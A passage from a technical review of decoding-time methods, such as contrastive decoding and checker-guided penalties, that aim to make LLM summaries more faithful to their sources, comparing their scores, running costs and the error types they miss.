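They also tested this combination of checkers on WikiHow's how-to articles, to see whether it works outside news. Re-ranking lowered the DAE error rate from 60.2 to 47.0 and raised the FactCC score from 87.2 to 91.1. But these two checkers had again helped choose the summaries, so the scores would probably have improved even if the combination worked badly on such articles.

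Lookahead steers with BS-Fact alone, so its 13-point drop in DAE errors on XSum is better evidence. DAE still had some influence on the method, because Wan and colleagues tried eleven values for lookahead's weight on validation data and chose the one with the best average over all their scores, including DAE. But choosing among eleven values can't have produced a drop of that size.

Harary and colleagues chose the cut-off for their PrefixNLI penalty partly by MiniCheck results on development data. MiniCheck is also their main measure, which is another reason to give weight to the smaller gains in GPT-4.1's ratings. CAD, AdaCAD and CFB use no checker while generating text, so this kind of selection doesn't inflate their scores.

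### A steered small model or a larger one?

Somebody who wants more faithful summaries can also use a larger model. Harary and colleagues' results allow a comparison of both the scores and the time per summary, all for instruction-tuned LLaMA models on one A100 graphics processor:

| Model and decoding | MiniCheck, XSum | Seconds, XSum | MiniCheck, CNN/DailyMail | Seconds, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
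| 1B, ordinary | 66.7 | 1.7 | 71.7 | 1.9 |
| 1B with CAD | 70.1 | 13.3 | 75.5 | 20.0 |
| 1B with penalty | 74.8 | 4.8 | 79.2 | 5.7 |
| 3B, ordinary | 76.2 | 3.1 | 80.1 | 4.5 |
| 3B with penalty | 82.4 | 5.4 | 85.8 | 7.2 |
| 8B, ordinary | 81.5 | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.8 |
| 8B with penalty | 87.0 | 7.2 | 90.8 | 9.2 |

The unsteered 3B model scored higher than the steered 1B model on both datasets and was faster. The gap in scores was larger with OLMo, another model family. On XSum, its steered 1B model scored 76.1 and took 6.6 seconds, while its unsteered 7B model scored 85.2 and took 7.4 seconds.

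The choice between a steered 3B model and an unsteered 8B one is closer. They take about the same time, and each has the higher MiniCheck score on one dataset. The 3B model with its checker needs about half the memory, which could make it the better choice on a phone or laptop. The last row applies to users who already run the largest model they can, and there the penalty still adds 5.5 points on XSum and 2.9 on CNN/DailyMail.

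Wang and colleagues' results are more favourable to steering a smaller model. Llama3-8B with CAD matched the unsteered 70B model's AlignScore on CNN/DailyMail (91.4) and beat it by 1.6 points on XSum and 6.7 on TofuEval. But the unsteered 8B model was already within 1.7 points of the 70B model on both news datasets. AlignScore may not be very sensitive to the advantages of larger or better-trained models. On XSum, the instruction-tuned 70B model had a lower AlignScore than the base version (82.4 against 85.3), although its ROUGE-L was far higher (23.2 against 14.4).

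The penalty adds fewer points as models grow, whereas Shi and colleagues found that CAD's gain on CNN/DailyMail was steady across OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The choice of baseline may also explain this difference. Random sampling introduces unlikely words at every model size, so a method that reduces the randomness could help large models about as much as small ones.

### What about current models?

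Much of this evidence comes from old models. Zhang and colleagues published their paper in April 2026 but tested models from 2023 and 2024. One obstacle to testing newer models is that CAD, CFB and the PrefixNLI penalty all need the model's logits, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide. Those companies could steer the models themselves, and outsiders could still re-rank several finished summaries.

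The low ratings for unsupported claims in *Faithful by Design* showed that recent models have some room for improvement, but automatic scores are a poor guide to how much. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) reports an AlignScore of 83.5 on CNN/DailyMail for one of OpenAI's GPT models without steering. Llama3-70B, an older model, scored 91.4 on Wang and colleagues' sample of the same dataset. The GPT model may have scored lower simply because it rephrased more.

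The same paper gives clearer evidence that the scores may be unreliable. With one of the reasoning strategies it tests, the GPT model's AlignScore on CNN/DailyMail dropped from 83.5 to 6.4, while its score from SummaC, an entailment-based checker, fell only from 45.5 to 40.4. The two checkers probably can't both be right about those summaries. A low AlignScore for a current model may therefore come more from the checker's mistakes than from errors that steering could remove.

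Gains on stronger models would also be harder to measure. In Harary and colleagues' tests, the penalty removed about a quarter of the unsupported sentences from LLaMA summaries. If it did the same for a model whose summaries had only 3% unsupported sentences, the rate would fall to 2.25%. Even if the checker made no errors and the sentences were independent, a study would need about 3,600 sentences per method for that difference to reach two standard errors.

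### Running costs

Xu measured 0.042 seconds per token for ordinary decoding and 0.077 for CAD on CNN/DailyMail, an increase of 83%. At those rates, a 56-token summary takes 2.4 seconds with ordinary decoding and 4.3 seconds with CAD.

CAD processes only about 10% more tokens, but the delay is much longer than that increase would suggest. The model can read the whole source in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token of the summary, and CAD doubles the number of those passes. Xu points out that the program could run the two prompts in parallel, which would use more memory.

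Harary and colleagues report a far larger slowdown. CAD took 7.6 times as long as ordinary decoding on XSum and 10.4 times as long on CNN/DailyMail. A second run of the model shouldn't add that much time. Their program may have processed the whole article again for every new token instead of storing the intermediate results. The software they used for their own checker does store them. The finding that CAD is about three times slower than the penalty may therefore be due more to differences between the two programs than to the methods.

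CAD runs the model twice, but Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the computation it adds can't include the second run. They estimate that CAD adds 49 million operations to the base model's 3.4 trillion, or about 0.001%. The 49 million equals 3 × 32,000 × 512, which looks like three operations for each token in Llama 2's vocabulary at each of 512 positions. That would cover combining the two sets of scores, but not computing the second set. By the same estimate, CFB's fixed bonus adds more computation than CAD, although the fixed bonus needs only one run.

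The measured times in the same paper don't match the estimates of added computation. COIECD, which like CAD runs the model with and without the source, took 3.2 seconds per CNN/DailyMail article, more than twice as long as the fixed bonus. The token-aware version of CFB was the slowest, even though it is estimated to add less than 0.01% to the computation. The paper has no measured time for CAD.

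The slowdown varies more for methods that use a checker. The PrefixNLI penalty made the 1B model 2.8 to 2.9 times slower but the 8B model only 1.4 times slower, because the checker stays the same size while the summariser grows. Harary and colleagues calculated that the penalty should need about seven times as many operations with the 1B model, but the measured slowdown was smaller because stored results and parallel processing saved much of the time.

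Lookahead is the slowest method. Wan and colleagues needed about 33 hours to summarise the XSum test set with it and 70 hours for CNN/DailyMail, compared with about 4 hours for ordinary beam search. In Harary and colleagues' test with the 1B model, lookahead took 114 seconds per XSum article and 159 seconds per CNN/DailyMail article, while ordinary decoding took less than two seconds.

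## Which errors does steering leave or cause?

Steering can remove words with no basis in the source, but it often misses false claims made from the source's own words. It can also suppress correct statements that the source supports only indirectly, such as a total or a conclusion. Some methods use a checker to judge the claim itself, so they work only as well as the checker does. Most summary tests use news articles, and results are less encouraging in the few tests on long documents, legal text and conflicting sources.

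### Right words, wrong claim

Take this invented source:

> The board did not dismiss the director; it dismissed the auditor. The union called the decision unfair.

A model can turn these two sentences into several false summaries:

| Error | Summary |
|---|---|
| Lost negation | The board dismissed the director |
| Swapped roles | The director dismissed the auditor |
| Wrong attribution | The board called the decision unfair |
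| Merged events | The board dismissed the director and the auditor |

The only word here that the source lacks is "and", so a bonus for the source's words does little to prevent these errors. Contrasting methods have a similar problem, because the source makes both "director" and "auditor" more likely. Suppose that the model has written "The board dismissed the" and leans slightly towards the wrong word. With invented probabilities, a contrast strength of 0.5 for CAD and a bonus of 1 for CFB, the results are:

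| Next token | With the source | Without the source | After CAD | After CFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| director | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| auditor | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| chairman | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

Both methods almost eliminate "chairman", which is not in the source. But both also make "director" slightly more likely than it was before.

The same thing happened with a real model in a question-answering example from Zhang and colleagues. In the passage, a survey measured the Great Wall of China at 21,196 kilometres (13,171 miles), far more than the earlier estimate of 8,850 kilometres. With COIECD, the model answered that the wall is "about 13,171 miles (8,850 kilometers) long", presenting two different estimates from the passage as the same length.

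Harary and colleagues found a news summary that merged two events. The FBI had charged a Philadelphia woman with trying to join ISIS, and that same week the authorities arrested two women in New York over an alleged bomb plot. The summary said all three faced charges of trying to join ISIS, and an early version of the team's checker accepted it. After further training on subtle errors, including false generalisations like this one, the checker's F1 on errors that models had made on their own rose from 44.7 to 47.6.

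Overall faithfulness scores don't show which of these errors steering removes. For their PrefixNLI tests, Harary and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to list each summary's errors under seven headings, such as attaching a fact to the wrong person or presenting an opinion as fact. They report only the final rating from 1 to 5, so the effect on each type of error is unknown. Zhang and colleagues report a contradiction rate, as judged by GPT-4o, of 0.12 for CAD, 0.09 for AdaCAD and 0.05 for the token-aware version of CFB. But half of the outputs were answers to NQ-Swap questions, where a contradiction is often a name the model learned in training. The lower rate may therefore not mean fewer lost negations or swapped roles in summaries.

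### Correct statements that steering can suppress

Many steering methods use a narrower test of faithfulness than the annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025). Under those rules, a faithful sentence may paraphrase the source, use a broader term, combine facts from different places or draw a conclusion that the source supports.

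A fixed bonus for words from the source favours "dismissed" over "sacked" if the source uses "dismissed", but it is a bigger problem for totals that the source doesn't state. Suppose an article describes a crash that injured three people in one car and four in another, and the model has written "The crash injured". The model gives "seven" a probability of 0.60, "four" 0.30 and "several" 0.10. Only "four" occurs in the article, so a bonus of 1 raises its probability to 0.54 and lowers that of "seven" to 0.40. Greedy decoding then writes "four" instead of the correct total, "seven", which it would have written without steering.

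CAD handles this case better because it doesn't depend on whether the word occurs in the article. If the model would give "seven" a probability of 0.05 and "four" 0.10 without the article, CAD raises "seven" from 0.60 to 0.79. But this works only if the model has done the addition correctly.

Conclusions that draw on distant source sentences are harder for some checkers to verify. For example, a report might say on its first page that a firm needs a licence to trade, and on its tenth that the firm has lost its licence. "The firm can no longer trade" follows from the two statements together but from neither alone. The re-ranking score from Falke's team compares a summary sentence with one source sentence at a time, so it would probably give this conclusion a low score. The faithfulness measure in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* has the same weakness, because it splits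 the summary into small facts and gives each one the highest entailment score from any single source sentence.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A checker that reads the whole source can still let a false word through or penalise a correct one. On the RAGTruth fragments, the PrefixNLI checker's F1 was 47.6 for the 16,395 unsupported fragments and 95.0 for the 194,283 supported ones. These figures imply that it catches about 53% of the unsupported fragments and wrongly flags about 6% of the supported ones. Because supported fragments are much more common, about 57% of all flags are false alarms. The rates may differ during writing, when the checker judges the model's candidate words (about six per step with the smallest model) instead of fragments of finished summaries.

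F1 also gives the number of mistakes for each correct flag. If TP counts the correct flags, FP the false alarms and FN the missed errors, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} \qquad \frac{FP + FN}{TP} = 2\left(\frac{1}{F_1} - 1\right)$$

In the first third of a sentence, the checker has an F1 of 27.0, so it makes 5.4 mistakes (false alarms or missed errors) for every error it catches. Over all fragments, it makes 2.2. Errors are probably rarer so early in a sentence, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. But early errors matter more, because a wrong subject can lead the model to write a whole sentence about the wrong person.

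Harary and colleagues gave one main cause for each of the 60 mistakes they read, half of them accepted errors and half rejected correct fragments:

| Main cause | Accepted errors | Rejected correct fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake in a clear case | 16 | 6 |
| Misled by similar or different wording | 10 | 4 |
| Failed to follow an inference | – | 13 |
| Fragment too short or ambiguous | 1 | 4 |
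| Needs outside knowledge | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong human label | 2 | 2 |

Seventeen of the 30 false alarms involved an inference or a paraphrase. The penalty therefore tends to suppress some of the correct statements that a bonus for using the source's words also suppresses. The checker could also wrongly accept "The board dismissed the director", because the sentence differs from the source mainly by a missing negation.

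Harary and colleagues suggest using the checker more selectively, for example only at punctuation marks or when the model's uncertainty is high. That would save time and probably reduce false alarms. But a check at a punctuation mark comes after the model has written the wrong word, when the error is harder to correct.

### Sources that contradict one another

Summarising several documents faithfully is harder than summarising one, even when the documents don't disagree. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models without steering and found that, on average, up to 75% of a summary's content was hallucinated, with more errors towards the end.

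Contrasting methods usually treat all the documents as one source. If one report says that a company cut its waste by 8% and another says 5%, both numbers become more likely with the documents than without them. The contrast then favours both over other numbers but gives no reason to prefer either one. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested this with 568 questions about invented company facts that no model could have learned in training. Each question came with one correct document and four that were outdated, wrong or irrelevant. The percentages of correct answers were:

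| Model | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD | Dual-confidence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 21.5 |
| Phi-3-medium | 15.0 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 20.3 |

CAD and AdaCAD made almost no difference. The dual-confidence method did better by contrasting the documents with one another. If $z_{\text{all}}$ stands for the logits with all the documents, and $z_{\text{best}}$ and $z_{\text{worst}}$ for the logits with only the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring document, the new logits are

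$$z = z_{\text{all}} + \epsilon\,(z_{\text{best}} - z_{\text{worst}})$$

A document's score combines the model's estimate of whether the document contains enough information to answer the question and the model's confidence in the next token when it reads only that document. The strength $\epsilon$ is the difference between the best and worst scores, capped at 1. Without the estimate, the smallest model's accuracy fell by 6.3 points, to below that of ordinary decoding, probably because a document with a wrong figure can make the model as confident as one with the right figure.

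Even the best result was about one correct answer in five. The models saw a document's date only if the text mentioned it, so they often had little evidence of which figure was current.

Choosing the best document also works better for answering questions than for writing summaries. A faithful summary of two conflicting reports should say that they conflict, and a method that amplifies one report could hide the conflict. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) avoids this problem by merging the viewpoints before the model writes. The resulting summaries were more faithful and varied less between models than when the model reconciled the viewpoints while writing. *NTS-CoT* (2026), which covers news timelines drawn from many articles, uses step-by-step prompting instead of steering. It warns that changes to decoding can make text incoherent and even increase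 hallucination.

Pandey and Singh tested a checker on multi-document news summaries in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding via Constrained Optimization for Multi-Document Summarization* (2026). Their method ranks several candidate summaries by probability, support, contradiction and repetition, then rewrites weak passages up to three times. On 17 examples, it raised MiniCheck scores by 65.7% in relative terms but reduced contradictions by only 5.8%. With so few examples, even the large gain is uncertain, and the small drop in contradictions gives little reason to think the method resolves conflicts between documents.

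Pandey and Singh also had a problem with re-ranking. With a beam size of four, six baseline systems had identical scores to four decimal places, as if the candidates were all the same. They attribute this to the model assigning too high a probability to each next word. But beam search normally keeps different token sequences, so a bug could also be the cause. To fix this, they kept one beam-search candidate and drew the others by nucleus sampling.

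### Very long sources

A long source often calls for a long summary, and steering seems to lose its effect near the end. *Hallucinate at the Last* tested AdaCAD on Wikipedia articles of about 7,000 tokens, with summaries by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct of up to 30% of the article's length. The faithfulness scores for each fifth of the summary, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
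|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| AdaCAD | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Summarising in chunks, then merging | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

AdaCAD raised faithfulness by an average of 0.055 in the first four fifths of the summary but did not change it in the last fifth. Llama's attention shifts from the article to its own text as the summary grows, which may explain this. If the article barely affects the next word by then, the probabilities with and without it are nearly the same, and AdaCAD has little difference to amplify. In Mistral-7B, attention stayed more even, and faithfulness did not consistently fall at the end.

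Working in chunks gives the model a shorter source to read and a shorter summary to write each time. This raised the score for the last fifth of the summary by 0.11, although AdaCAD did better in the first half. Steering each chunk might combine both advantages, but the study did not try this.

Checkers also have length limits. Harary and colleagues trained their checker on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, less than a third the length of one of these articles, so its accuracy on longer documents is uncertain.

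*LORE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents another method, which looks for a more faithful replacement for each new prediction and merges the scores of the prediction and its replacement. When summarising one requested aspect of long documents, a model using this method produced summaries 5.8% better than the same model without it.

### Law and medicine

Legal text should suit steering, because exact wording matters and copying is often acceptable. In practice, CAD and AdaCAD helped with short answers but not with long ones. Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, compared them on five legal tasks, none of which was summarisation. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AlignScores against the source passages were:

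| Task | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD | CoCoLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers from contracts | 76.3 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| Questions on Australian law | 59.9 | 59.0 | 59.4 | 60.9 |
| Questions on financial regulations | 90.8 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 96.0 |
| Questions on human rights judgments | 89.7 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 92.3 |
| Analysis of US federal cases | 74.0 | 66.4 | 66.5 | 79.5 |

CoCoLex, the team's own method, copies from the source more when the model is unsure. It compares the model's current internal state with its state at each point in the source, and favours the tokens that followed the most similar points. The new distribution is

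$$p = \lambda_t\, p_{\text{model}} + (1-\lambda_t)\, p_{\text{copy}} \qquad \lambda_t = e^{-H_t/\log|V|}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The method also smooths $\lambda_t$ over recent steps. The push at any one word can be mild. In the bakery example, the entropy of 1.14 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give copying a weight of about 0.10. Even if the copying distribution put all its probability on "Lyon", "Paris" would still lead by 0.43 to 0.39.

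An expert on the European Court of Human Rights also rated answers to 25 questions for faithfulness, from 1 to 5. Ordinary decoding averaged 4.24, AdaCAD 3.84 and CoCoLex 4.44. Ordinary decoding and AdaCAD had almost the same AlignScore on this task, so the metric may have missed errors that a lawyer would notice. But with one rater and 25 questions, the 0.40 gap between the two methods could be due to chance. Santosh and colleagues note that CoCoLex does not explicitly reconcile conflicting precedents or combine several sources. Like any method that favours the source's words, CoCoLex could also copy a phrase and leave out the "not" before it.

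Lost negations are a particular worry in medicine, where a doctor's note may consist largely of findings such as "no sign of pneumonia". As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of token steering on summaries of clinical text. The closest studies cover other tasks:

- *Mitigating Hallucinations of Large Language Models in Medical Information Extraction* (2024) compares contrastive methods, including CAD, on six tasks such as finding medical terms in Chinese text.
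- *CCD* (2025) steers radiology reports that a model writes from images, with help from a classifier trained to recognise disease.
- *AgenticSum* (2026) does produce clinical summaries, but it finds and revises unsupported passages after the model has written them. It made hallucinations less severe without eliminating them, and it does not deal with subtle omissions.

### Access to the model's scores

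Commercial services often withhold the logits. Some methods can work with less than that, while others need even more:

| Method | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Re-ranking | Several finished summaries |
| CFB, fixed bonus | Logits, or a way to add a bonus to chosen tokens |
| PrefixNLI penalty | Scores for the likeliest tokens at each step |
| CAD and AdaCAD | Token scores with and without the source |
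| Lookback Lens | Attention weights |
| CFB, token-aware version | Logits, attention weights and token vectors |
| CoCoLex | Token probabilities and internal states |

A service that returned scores for a short list of likely tokens could support the PrefixNLI penalty, which considers at most 20 candidates per step for LLaMA models. But unless the service ran the checker itself, the user would have to request one token at a time and send the article and the summary so far with each request. For an average CNN/DailyMail article of 781 tokens and a summary of 56 tokens, the user would send 56 requests containing about 44,000 article tokens in total. CAD would need another 56 requests without the article. Re-ranking avoids these repeated requests because it needs only finished text.
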